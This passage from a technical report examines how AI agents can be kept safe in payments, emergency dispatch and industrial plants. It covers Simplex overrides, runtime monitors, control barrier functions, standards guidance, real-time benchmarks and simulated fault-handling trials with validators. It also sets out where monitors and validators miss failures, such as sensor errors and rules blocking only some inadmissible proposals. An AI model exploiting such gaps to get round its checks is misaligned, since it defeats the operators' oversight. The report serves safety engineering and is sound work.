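A third reply takes up Littlewood and Strigini's point about prior reasons for confidence. A component may be so simple that engineers can check it completely and believe it has no faults at all. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby showed in 2012 how to combine this belief with ordinary test results. If either of two components can bring the system to a safe state, then:

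probability of failure on demand ≤ probability that the complex component fails × probability that the simple one has any fault

This avoids the problem Butler and Finelli described, because a component with no faults can't fail together with anything. If an agent mishandles one fault in 100, and engineers put the chance of any mistake in the simple component at 1 percent, the bound is 1 in 10,000. But the engineers' 1 percent is a judgement rather than a measurement. Even a flawless program would fail if it had the wrong trip temperature.

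### What each sector can count

Failure rates are easiest to show for payments. If a bank screens a million payments a day and sees no disastrous errors, such as draining the wrong account, in three days, it can show that such errors happen less than once in a million payments. It needs far fewer payments to measure everyday errors. If it checks 10,000 payments and finds 1 percent wrongly refused, the true rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 percent.

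Even so, the bank cannot count every error. When it refuses a payment, it often never learns whether the payment was fraudulent, unless it deliberately lets a small random sample through. The formula also does not account for errors that come in clusters. A faulty update could affect about 40,000 payments in an hour, after months in which the error rate looked excellent. Counting errors only measures how the current version handles current frauds, so the bank also needs a way to stop a bad version quickly.

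Ambulance services have fewer cases. The nearly 10 million calls a year in England come to about 27,000 a day. Suppose one service takes 2,000 calls a day and 1 percent of them involve a cardiac arrest. It would see 1,000 arrests in 50 days, enough to measure a miss rate of around 5 percent to within about 1.4 percentage points. Measuring the miss rate for rarer conditions would take years. Finding out what was wrong with each patient is harder than collecting enough cases. The service needs records from crews and hospitals, and a caller who was told to wait and then got better, or went to hospital by taxi, may leave no record that anyone can match to the call.

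A plant may produce almost no cases in which its safety function has to act. If the refinery's function has to act once in ten years, collecting 300 cases would take 3,000 years at one plant, or 30 years across 100 similar plants. Engineers instead count failures of individual parts, since thousands of plants use the same kinds of valve and sensor, and staff can test a valve by closing it during maintenance. Nobody has a comparable way to split a learned model into parts with known failure rates.

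### Letting a simple component overrule the agent

Engineers therefore often leave the complex component unproven and prove a simpler one that can overrule it. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* in 2001. It has a complex controller that performs well but may contain faults, a simple controller that performs less well but can be verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller had a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

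The engineers first work out which states of the plant the simple controller can still rescue. In each cycle, the decision module reads the sensors and calculates where the plant could be by the next check if the complex controller stays in control. If the simple controller could still rescue the plant from there, the complex controller's command goes through; otherwise, the simple controller takes over. This works however good or bad the agent's decisions are, as long as the decision module never waits too long to switch.

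How long is too long depends on a few numbers. Suppose a vessel has a limit of 10 bar, and the worst command an agent could give raises the pressure by 0.2 bar a second. The decision module checks once a second, the relief valve takes two seconds to respond, the sensor may read 0.3 bar too low, and the pressure rises another 0.5 bar after the valve opens. The module must then switch at a reading of 8.6 bar:

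10 − 0.2 × (1 + 2) − 0.3 − 0.5 = 8.6

If the valve has aged and takes five seconds, the pressure can reach 10.6 bar even though the decision module worked as designed. The calculation also fails if the agent can find a command that raises the pressure faster than expected, perhaps by using two valves at once.

Runtime assurance is the broader term for putting a monitor and a fallback around a component that nobody can fully verify. Examples include a validator that checks a language model's proposals before a plant carries them out, and a rule that an agent may block no more than 50 accounts an hour. Monitoring the pressure in a plant is much easier than trying to recognise the agent's mistakes, because it requires no knowledge of the agent.

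*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor of the harder kind for cars. It is meant to detect when an AI component fails without an error signal, then trigger a safe state. The paper argues that engineers can certify the monitor even if they can't certify the AI. This division is sensible, but its benefit depends on how many failures the monitor catches. If a component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 90 percent of these failures, one failure in 10,000 hours remains, which is ten times too many even for SIL 1. To get below one in a million hours, the monitor must miss fewer than one failure in 1,000. By the testing rule, showing this would require the monitor to catch about 3,000 real failures without missing any.

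Control barrier functions, which Aaron Ames and other control engineers developed, correct the agent's commands a little at a time instead of switching it off. The engineers define a quantity h that is positive while the plant is safe and zero at the limit. The filter then lets h shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

In each cycle, the filter selects the command closest to the agent's own that meets this condition. For the refinery's steam, h could be 280°C minus the temperature. With α at 0.05 per second, the temperature may rise by at most 1°C a second at 260°C, by 0.25°C a second at 275°C, and not at all at 280°C. If the agent's valve setting would heat the steam by 2°C a second at 260°C, the filter replaces it with the nearest setting that heats it by 1°C a second.

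The mathematical guarantee covers only the temperature that the sensor reports. If the sensor reads 5°C too low, the filter will let the steam rise towards 285°C. The filter also needs a model of how each valve setting changes the temperature, and at least one setting must always meet the condition, which is impossible if the cooling water is gone.

| Method | Sensors | Model of the plant | Time |
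|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The largest possible error is known | The worst the agent can do, and what the simple controller can rescue | The next check and the handover both finish before the plant is beyond rescue |
| Runtime monitor | The monitor can see the dangerous condition | Limits that really do mark off the dangerous states | The fallback works after the alarm |
| Control barrier function | Readings are accurate, or the limit includes a margin | How each command changes the plant | The filter runs in every control cycle and the equipment responds quickly |

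Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a language-model agent needs more than one such check. The agent's plan can be checked against its instructions before it starts, but checking that the system is certified for its surroundings requires sensor data, and checking that a movement stays within physical limits is possible only during the movement. They conclude that a single filter on the model's text can't cover all three. They also note that guarantees from control barrier functions weaken when assumptions about the environment don't hold.

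The argument about timing is convincing, but their proof allows one component to contain all three stages, so it doesn't really show how many separate components a designer needs. Adding layers also doesn't reduce the chance of failure as adding backups does, because each layer guards against a different problem. If each of the three layers has a 1 percent chance of failing, the system's chance of failing can be as high as 3 percent, which meets only SIL 1. For SIL 2, each layer would have to fail less than about once in 300 demands. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating these probabilities as an open problem.

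### What happens when the simple component takes over

All these designs need a safe state to fall back on, and a plant usually has one. The refinery can close the inlet valve without knowing what caused the fault, and the pipe will be safe whether the agent was right or wrong. Stopping the feed does not make every plant safe, since some chemical reactors still need cooling afterwards. Restarting equipment also carries risks, but engineers can study these problems in advance.

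A bank has no equivalent. If it releases a transfer, it may not get the money back, and Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes starting a financial transaction as irreversible. The bank therefore can't copy the Simplex approach of letting the agent carry on until the last recoverable moment, because that moment comes before the payment leaves. If the bank holds the transfer, it can release it later, but the customer may miss the rent or be unable to complete a house purchase.

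Whether holding or releasing is the better fallback depends on how many of the undecided transfers are fraudulent. Suppose a needless hold does a customer €5 of harm on average, and a missed fraud costs €1,000. If 1 in 1,000 undecided transfers is fraudulent, holding all 1,000 does €4,995 of harm and releasing them does €1,000. If 20 in 1,000 are fraudulent, which is plausible when the agent is slow mainly on suspicious cases, holding does €4,900 of harm and releasing does €20,000. Holding is the better choice when more than about 0.5 percent are fraudulent. The €5 is only an average, and a needless hold does much more harm to someone stranded abroad.

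An ambulance service can send a vehicle whenever the agent fails, though that vehicle is then unavailable to the next person who needs it. The service can manage this if the agent fails on one call in 1,000, but not if the agent goes down completely. With 100 calls an hour and 30 free ambulances, sending one to every caller would use up the fleet in 18 minutes. A dispatch centre therefore needs a second fallback for outages, probably the fixed questions that call handlers used before the agent, and enough staff who still know how to use them.

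A bank's fallback that is harmless for one payment can leave thousands of people unable to buy food if it applies to every payment for a day. Tests should include the case in which every decision falls back at once, because this will happen if a shared model fails or a network connection is lost.

### What the standards and official guidance allow

No finished standard yet sets requirements for AI inside a safety function in a plant. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report, so it describes problems and possible methods but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. BSI, the British standards body, still lists the report as current.

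*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) shows how engineers can use the report. The report sorts AI by how it is used, from usage level A1, where the AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to level D, where it has no influence on the safety function. It also sorts the technology into three classes by whether engineers can develop and review it with existing methods: fully for class I, partly for class II, and not at all for class III. A large language model would presumably fall into class III.

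Flehmig and colleagues' own example is a system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, a learned model forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic closes the valves when the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn, regardless of the forecast. This puts the AI at level D. They let the model and the shutdown use the same sensors. Sharing sensors does not weaken the shutdown, but if a sensor fails, both may miss the leak, so the forecast should not count as an extra layer of protection. They tested the model on recorded gas releases in a rectangular channel because they knew of no open data from a ship.

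The report suggests three designs for making AI more tolerant of errors: a conventional backup the system can switch to, a supervisor that keeps the AI's actions within limits, and several models that vote. The first two closely resemble the methods described above. Voting has the weakness that Butler and Finelli identified.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1 is to contain requirements for AI within a safety function and for conventional functions that guard equipment run by AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 2 covers guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still described the standard as under development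 that October. It will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Legal duties come from laws such as the EU's Machinery Regulation.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, issued joint advice on using AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concludes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because it is unreliable and can invent information. Models have improved since then, but better average performance does not show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The agencies also warn that AI may miss the equipment's strict time limits, a concern that applies however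 accurate the model is, and that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice.

Under this voluntary advice, firms would set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, make sure that conventional automation or manual control can take over, and include AI failures in their safety procedures. They would also limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. A person can't usefully be in that loop when a fault leaves 72 seconds to respond, so a firm following the advice would use the agent only for forecasts, maintenance planning and slower adjustments that an operator can check.

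## Experiments in which the world moves while a model decides

Researchers can test the agencies' worry that AI may miss a plant's time limits, but most tests of AI agents pause the simulated world while the model computes. A program describes the situation to the model, waits for an answer and carries out the chosen action before the simulation resumes. A model that takes a minute over each move therefore gets the same score as one that takes a tenth of a second, if they choose the same moves. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 other setups for testing agents and found that in nine of them, nothing ever changes while the model computes.

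A running clock does more than make some answers late, because it also makes answers out of date. Pan and colleagues measure this with the action age, which is the time from the observation to the moment the action takes effect:

action age = latency + wait until the action takes effect

In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the board. The snake moved every 667 milliseconds, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer. By then the snake had moved down, and turning left led it into a fatal decoy.

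The wait for a controller to accept a command can matter as much as the agent's latency. Pressure in the vessel from the previous section can rise by 0.2 bar a second. If an agent answers three seconds after a reading, but the controller only accepts a new command five seconds after the reading, the pressure may by then be 1 bar higher than the agent's answer assumed.

### The same models with the clock paused and running

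In an earlier experiment, reported in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the best balance between speed and quality depends on the task. They used versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions usually decide better but answer more slowly. Storing the parameters less precisely makes a model faster but somewhat worsens its decisions.

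In HFTBench, a simulation of high-speed share trading, the exchange gives faster agents better prices. The largest model did best. Storing its parameters less precisely cut its latency from 1.3 to 0.7 seconds and raised its return for the day from 17 to 27 percent. Reducing the precision further cut latency to 0.62 seconds but lowered the return to 13 percent because the decisions got worse. A model half the size lost money, and it lost more when it answered faster.

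In the fighting game Street Fighter, a model with 3 billion parameters that answered in 0.2 seconds beat the larger models. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so answering any faster would not have helped.

The trading data cover two shares on a single day, and the 27 percent return that day suggests that the simulated prices were more favorable than real ones would have been. The finding that speed doesn't help a bad trader is more convincing than the exact figures.

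In RealtimeBench (October 2026), Pan and colleagues tested the same models on the same tasks with the clock paused and with it running. The benchmark has 180 tasks, 30 in each of six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The models receive a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. When the clock is running, a model's previous action continues while it computes the next one. Models are scored from 0 to 100 on their progress towards a target set for each game.

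Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI that took about 19 seconds per answer, with Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI that took half a second. The table gives each model's average score across the six games.

| Clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 43.85 | 28.31 |
| Live | 1.51 | 13.51 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.50 | 10.89 |
| Twice as fast | 1.47 | 6.62 |

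GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games with the clock paused, but achieved almost nothing with it running. In Snake, its typical answer took 14 seconds, during which the snake moved 21 times.

Jev also lost more than half its score when the game kept moving while it decided. In Snake, its score fell from 39.7 to 15.0, and to 2.5 when the game ran 1.5 times as fast. At that speed the snake moves every 0.44 seconds. About one in 20 of Jev's answers takes at least that long, and a single late turn can end the game.

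Speed alone was not enough to score well either. Open-Jev-2B, a small open decision model, answered faster than Jev on average but scored only 1.65. StartLux 27B, a larger decision model, had the best score under the live clock, 16.62, and took 0.82 seconds to answer.

A ranking from a paused test can therefore reverse when the test runs in real time. Whether it does depends on how much changes while the model is computing. An answer that takes 19 seconds would fit easily into the five-minute delay in Gould's refinery, but the fuel valves on a ship's boiler must close within four seconds.

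### Accuracy, calibration and cost of single decisions

Screening a payment usually takes one decision rather than a long series. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark from October, contains 92,125 questions with fixed lists of answers, such as whether a message is phishing. It also includes 138 simulated environments for longer tasks, and the paper tests 30 models in all.

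Each model had to give a probability for every possible answer. Chen and colleagues scored these probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = sum over all answers of (probability given − correct value)²

The correct value is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a model that assigns a probability of 90 percent to the right answer scores 0.02, and one that assigns 90 percent to the wrong answer scores 1.62. The score depends on both accuracy and calibration, and confident mistakes raise it sharply.

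The table shows results for some of the models on the 78,362 questions that don't involve an agent's actions.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Brier score | Median latency | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasoning model | 81.1% | 0.232 | 2.3 s | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning model | 80.1% | 0.282 | 2.2 s | $15.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model, reasoning off | 71.2% | 0.461 | 1.3 s | $0.14 |
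| Gemma-4-31B | Open language model, reasoning off | 73.9% | 0.474 | 0.06 s | Own hardware |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | Decision model | 73.0% | 0.343 | 0.23 s | Own hardware |
| Jev | Decision model | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.32 s | $0.05 |

Jev was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 Luna and gave better probabilities, with a quarter of the latency and about a third of the cost. Claude Opus 5.5 was more accurate still, but it took seven times as long as Jev and cost 200 times as much. At these prices, a bank screening a million payments a day would pay $52 for Jev and $10,380 for Claude. Jev and Claude were about equally accurate on safety and moderation questions, but on tables and logs, which most resemble payment records, Claude scored 95 percent to Jev's 79 percent.

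A median of 2.3 seconds fits within the ten seconds allowed for a bank transfer, but the slowest answers may not. Pan and colleagues found that MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model that its developer promotes for its speed, had a median latency of 0.88 seconds in Mario, but one answer in 20 took at least 13.6 seconds. With that latency, a bank would miss the limit on at least one transfer in 20. Decision models can also have occasional slow answers. One that Alibaba offers online had a median of 0.53 seconds in Snake, but one answer in 20 took at least 6.5 seconds.

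Calibration matters as much as accuracy if a bank or ambulance service wants to choose its own confidence threshold. Gemma-4-31B assigned its answer a probability of at least 99.9 percent on 87 percent of the questions, though it was right on only 74 percent, so moving the threshold from 90 to 95 percent would change very few of its decisions.

Reasoning can make overconfidence worse. When the open model Qwen3.8-27B could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), its accuracy rose from 70 to 76 percent, but its average confidence rose from 81 to 97 percent and its Brier score got worse. A bank that referred payments to a person only when this model was less than 90 percent sure would probably refer few, even though about a quarter of the model's answers were wrong. Claude also reasons but had the best Brier score of all. The method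 may explain part of the difference, because Chen and colleagues had Claude write down its probabilities but calculated Qwen's from how likely it was to produce each answer.

### Why good single decisions can still add up to failure

An agent that investigates a suspicious account or responds to a plant fault makes several decisions in a row, and each one affects what it faces next. If a task takes 20 decisions and the agent has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right but can't recover from a mistake, it finishes the task in about 36 percent of attempts.

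Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on single steps was a poor guide to success on whole tasks. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, Jev and the open language model Qwen3.5-9B all chose correctly in 67.8 percent of recorded steps, but across 127 environments they succeeded in 26.5, 17.4 and 5.7 percent of attempts, respectively. The models probably differ in how serious their mistakes are or how well they recover from them.

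Gemma-4-31B had the highest success rate, 32.9 percent, while four small decision models reached at most 3.1 percent. Size probably explains much of this gap, because open language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters also succeeded in less than 6 percent of attempts. Vega is a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-27B, and the two did almost equally well (26.5 and 26.2 percent). OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna both as an ordinary language model and through an interface that returns only probabilities. The ordinary version succeeded more often (22.9 versus 16.9 percent). Chen and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra in these environments, so we don't know how the strongest reasoning models would do.

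An average over such different tasks is also hard to apply to any one job. Jev resolved 91 percent of simulated telephone-company support cases, choosing from a list of tools, but won none of 20 games against a chess program set to its weakest level.

Only 14 of the 138 environments, including driving, drone flight and some video games, keep moving while the model decides. In those, Chen and colleagues treat every decision as taking the model's median latency. This makes the runs repeatable but leaves out the occasional very slow answer. Alibaba's decision model would be treated as taking about half a second every time, although Pan and colleagues found that some of its answers took more than six seconds.

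### Using slow reasoning without waiting for it

Cutting a model's reasoning short to speed it up works badly. When Chen and colleagues stopped DiffusionGemma after 128 tokens, its accuracy fell to 56 percent, compared with 70 percent without any reasoning. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. When cut off at a fixed limit, R1 scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the faster DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason first, scored 0.39.

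Wen and colleagues built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that advance at a fixed rate. If the agent has no answer ready, the game applies a default action, such as continuing in the same direction. Their agent, AgileThinker, runs a slow model and a fast model together. The slow model works on a plan, and just before each move the fast model reads the slow model's unfinished reasoning and adapts it to the current state of the game.

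AgileThinker, which combines the fast and slow models, declined less than either model alone. Its score fell from 0.88 on the easiest games to 0.50 on the hardest, while the fast model's fell from 0.89 to 0.15. When the researchers cut the time per move to an eighth, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, and the slow model's from 0.92 to 0.05.

Barazandeh and colleagues gained far less by running two modes together on laboratory decisions. The games may suit the combination better because a plan stays useful for many moves and the fast model can use it before it is finished. A card payment has no later moves in which to use a plan. The time scale was also very different, with each move lasting six minutes in the test with a real clock. At the speed of the DeepSeek service used in that test, ten seconds would have allowed only about 210 tokens of reasoning.

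Another approach is to do the slow reasoning before the clock starts. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher for Jev. The teacher analyzed games that Jev had lost, returned to saved positions and tried other moves with the clock paused or slowed. It then wrote short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. Jev used them in games at full speed, the teacher revised them, and Pan and colleagues kept a new version only if it scored higher on a separate set of tasks.

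After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games, and the total cost was about $24. Jev played without help from the teacher, so it didn't have to wait for the slower model. The practice seems to have been essential. In a one-round comparison, instructions that the teacher wrote only from records of lost games gave a score of 13.08, while adding practice by both teacher and student raised it to 19.35.

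The same instructions also helped other models, though unevenly. They raised StartLux 4B's average score from 12 to 25, but about four-fifths of that gain came from a single game. StartLux 27B improved on average but got worse in two games. Even after teaching, Jev scored lower than it had with its original instructions and the clock paused.

Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, take this further and remove the model from the decision altogether. A language model writes a program for the task, tests it, revises it and then leaves the program to act alone. In November 2026 they argued that the trade-off between speed and quality is therefore "not fundamental". Their argument compares the model with its program:

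program's advantage = (program's skill − model's skill) + (model's loss from delay − program's loss from delay)

The RealtimeBench scores illustrate how a faster model can overtake a slower one when the clock runs. With the clock paused, Jev scored about 15.5 points lower than GPT-6.1-sol. Running the clock reduced Jev's score by about 27.5 points less than GPT-6.1-sol's, so Jev finished 12 points ahead.

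The equation is true by definition. It shows when a fast program would do better, but not that a good enough program exists for a given task. As evidence that such programs exist, Zheng and colleagues report tests on 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. Programs written by Claude Opus 5 scored 0.728 on average, compared with 0.656 for a standard method of learning by trial and error and 0.239 for the better of two open decision models. The programs completed the test in 96 seconds on an ordinary processor, while that decision model needed almost 74 hours on a graphics card.

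These results show that a language model can write good control programs, but they are weak evidence about the trade-off. The simulations waited for each action, so models lost no points for being slow. The decision models had no practice on the tasks, whereas Claude could revise its programs after repeated trials. Zheng and colleagues completed only one run in which a language model made the decisions directly. The model balanced the pole perfectly, but the run took 9.4 hours.

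Programs also don't suit every task. Wen and colleagues found that letting the slow model write code helped in a road-crossing game, where a simple calculation finds the safe path, but worked less well than choosing moves directly in the other two games. The trade-off has also partly moved to the preparation, since Claude needed 23 hours to write its 27 programs.

The greater benefit for a plant may be that engineers can check the program like any other fixed rule, which they cannot do with the language model that wrote it. It is hard to see how a short program could replace a language model on an emergency call, where the system has to interpret what a frightened caller is saying.

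### From games to payments, calls and plants

The scores in these experiments do not measure failure rates. RealtimeBench scores the furthest progress an agent makes in each game, regardless of what happens afterwards. Under this scoring, an agent that ran a plant well for an hour and then burst a pipe would keep its full score. The benchmark also has only ten test tasks per game, far fewer than the about 300 correctly handled faults needed to show a failure probability below 1 in 100.

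In the typed questions, Chen and colleagues balanced the answers in tasks about rare events, so a model sees far more positive cases than it would in practice. A model that correctly classifies 90 percent of frauds and 90 percent of honest payments would score well on a balanced test. But if one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, it would raise 111 false alarms for every fraud it caught.

Some of the questions are close to the decisions in this report. In 167 of them, the model must choose a triage level for an emergency-department visit. But those patients had already reached a hospital, and the model received a written record instead of a caller's voice. Chen and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show that a model is fit for decisions with medical, financial or safety consequences.

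The findings on single decisions are most useful for payments, because little about a transfer changes within ten seconds. A bank can measure a model's accuracy on recorded payments with fraud at its real base rate, then use the expected-error formula to account for late answers.

During an emergency call, new information arrives as the caller speaks. If a model spends 15 seconds on "he has fallen over" and the caller adds during that time that the man isn't breathing, the model's answer will be out of date when it arrives, even if it was right for the first sentence. A dispatch system therefore needs to restart or correct a decision when new information comes in, and testing it on finished transcripts won't show whether it can.

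Factory control most closely resembles the games because equipment keeps following the last command while the agent computes. The reversal between fast and slow models should also occur wherever conditions change substantially within the action age. Engineers can check this before any trial by multiplying the action age by the fastest possible rate of change. In the vessel whose pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a second, pressure can rise by 0.1 bar during a half-second answer and by 3.8 bar during a 19-second one, which is more than a third of the vessel's 10-bar limit.

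## Simulated plants: AI agents that respond to equipment faults

There is often time between a fault and an emergency shutdown to save production, as in the five-minute delay at Gould's refinery. Researchers have used simulated plants to test whether language-model agents can do this. The agents choose new temperature targets, start standby pumps or cut the feed. Conventional controllers still move the valves, and interlocks that the agents can't change still stop the plant if the agents fail.

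### Proposing, checking and falling back

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop behind several of these experiments. For example, if deposits build up in a reactor's cooling jacket, monitoring software detects the rising temperature and reports the likely fault. Another program looks up the affected equipment, its limits and the permitted actions in a database of the plant and adds them to the prompt. The language model then proposes an action, such as cutting the feed by a fifth, and a validator accepts or rejects it. If the validator rejects the action, the reason goes into the next prompt and the model tries again. If the model runs out of attempts, an engineered fallback takes over, such as a controlled shutdown. As in the Simplex architecture, the complex component, here the language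 model, never makes the final decision.

The validator can work from rules or from a simulation. A rule-based validator checks whether the named valve exists, whether the plant may switch from its current operating mode to the proposed one, and whether the action breaks a fixed limit. These checks take almost no time, but they don't account for the plant's physics. If the permitted range includes 60°C, the validator will accept a target of 60°C even when the cooling valve is already fully open and the reactor can't get below 70°C.

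A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a computer model, applies the proposed action and calculates what follows. It would catch the unreachable temperature. However, it misses anything the computer model leaves out, including faults that nobody has modelled, and it takes longer. The delay also recurs with every attempt:

time to a decision = number of attempts × (time to propose + time to check)

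If a proposal takes 5 seconds and a simulation takes 30 (invented figures), four attempts take 140 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds when the validator only applies rules. Vyas and colleagues therefore recommend allowing few attempts when using a simulation, and giving feedback on which limit was broken, at which device and by how much. Many plants need both kinds of check, with rules for changing the operating mode and a simulation for the settings within that mode.

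### A mixing module and a reactor

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested this loop on two simulated plants. In the first, a laboratory mixing module with four tanks, the model chooses the next operating mode and switches pumps and valves on or off. In the second, a stirred-tank reactor, it adjusts the targets for temperature, liquid level and inflow. The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two OpenAI models. They counted a run that ended in the fallback as a failure, even if the plant stayed safe.

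| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing module | Pump failure | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| | Weakened pump | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| | Clogging | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| | Sensor fault | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| | Leak | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| | Published total | 60/60 | 51/60 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling jacket | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| | Weakened pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10/10 | 4/10 |
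| | Published total | 28/30 | 23/30 |

The mixing module's totals include ten more runs than its five faults account for. The extra ten are probably the fault-free runs that the researchers had carried out with each model beforehand. If all ten succeeded, GPT-4o-mini's 41 successes in 50 runs would become 51 in 60, which matches the published 85 percent. The published average times also fit a sixth group of runs lasting about 30 seconds with one model and 35 with the other. But the paper doesn't explain the total, and the reactor's total leaves out fault-free runs. On the five faults alone, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 82 percent of the mixing-module runs.

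With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini switched on every device it needed but often switched on the main pump as well, although the planning step had already allowed for the fault. Of its 184 switch-on commands for this fault, 71 were unnecessary. With the faulty sensor, the planning step wrongly chose a bypass when the normal route still worked, and the next step carried out that plan without error.

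Retries didn't help GPT-4o-mini with the stuck cooling valve. Its first proposal passed in four of the ten runs, and four more attempts in each of the other six all failed. If each of those attempts had had the same 40 percent chance of passing, about 87 percent of the remaining runs would have succeeded. GPT-4.1-mini usually needed about two corrections for this fault but succeeded every time. Retries therefore help with occasional slips, but not when a model keeps making the same error.

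Both models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study also has limits that a better model would not remove. The monitoring software identified the fault for the model, and the simulation used for checking already contained that fault. Fifty successes in fifty runs would normally put the failure rate below about 6 percent with 95 percent confidence, but these runs repeated five faults ten times each, so they are much weaker evidence about the faults a real plant would have.

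Runs with GPT-4.1-mini took an average of 33 seconds in the mixing module and 52 seconds in the reactor, compared with 41 and 43 seconds for the other model. In the mixing module, one planning call and one action call to GPT-4.1-mini together took less than five seconds. The rest of the time went on further steps, database lookups, simulation and checking, so a faster model would shorten only part of the delay.

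### Judging the action instead of the diagnosis

An agent can identify a fault correctly and still make it worse, so Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose in *ADMITBench* judging the action separately from the diagnosis. The agent must submit a record of its intended action, its evidence and the checks it has made. A program then tests whether the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the agent has recognised the hazard, its authority and the plant's procedures allow the action, and the predicted consequences are acceptable. A record that fails any of these tests gets no score, so a good explanation can't make up for a forbidden action.

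The framework also treats waiting, checking a reading or calling a person as proper actions. In one case, the agent lacks the authority to intervene and must pass the decision on. The verdicts are only as good as the rules engineers have written for the plant. The first release, in August 2026, covers two simulated plants and contains no results for any model.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares validators on a simulated plant that makes acetone and purifies it in a distillation column. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 fault scenarios. The table shows the number of scenarios in which it stopped with each model and validator, and the average time per decision. "Rules" means the ADMIT tests without the prediction of consequences.

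| Check before acting | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 (8 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (76 s) | 13 (138 s) |
| Second call to the same model | 6 (20 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (66 s) | 15 (164 s) |
| Simulation | 7 (118 s) | 7 (336 s) | 7 (405 s) | 12 (109 s) |
| Rules | 5 (28 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (90 s) |
| Rules and simulation | 7 (99 s) | 7 (398 s) | 7 (361 s) | 9 (191 s) |

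The choice of validator made little difference with the three more capable models. Each scenario ran only once per combination, so a gap of one or two stops may be chance. The count of seven recurs largely because of the same seven scenarios, in which the condenser lost its cooling or a drum leaked. For the four condenser faults, a separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits, so shutting down may be the right response.

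The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained most from the rules. When a single pump failed, it did nothing without a validator, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Filling in the required record may have helped by steering it towards a usable command, rather than the rules helping by blocking bad actions. A fixed rule that starts the standby pump whenever the main one stops could probably have prevented the stops in these scenarios without any language model, but the comparison didn't include one. The 18 stops without an agent are therefore a weak baseline.

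Checking the agent's actions mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes instead of only after new events. With actions allowed every five minutes, the plant stopped in nine scenarios without a validator, in eleven with a second call to the same model as the validator, and in five with either the simulation or the rules. In one scenario, a drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped after about 13 minutes instead of 36. With the simulation, the agent reduced the feed and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

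The simulation was an exact copy of the plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the simulation ran. A real plant would offer neither advantage. The simulation covered only the next 30 minutes, while some faults took nearly three hours to stop the plant. In a separate test, the rules blocked only 12 of 20 proposals written to be inadmissible.

### A command that is safe only some of the time

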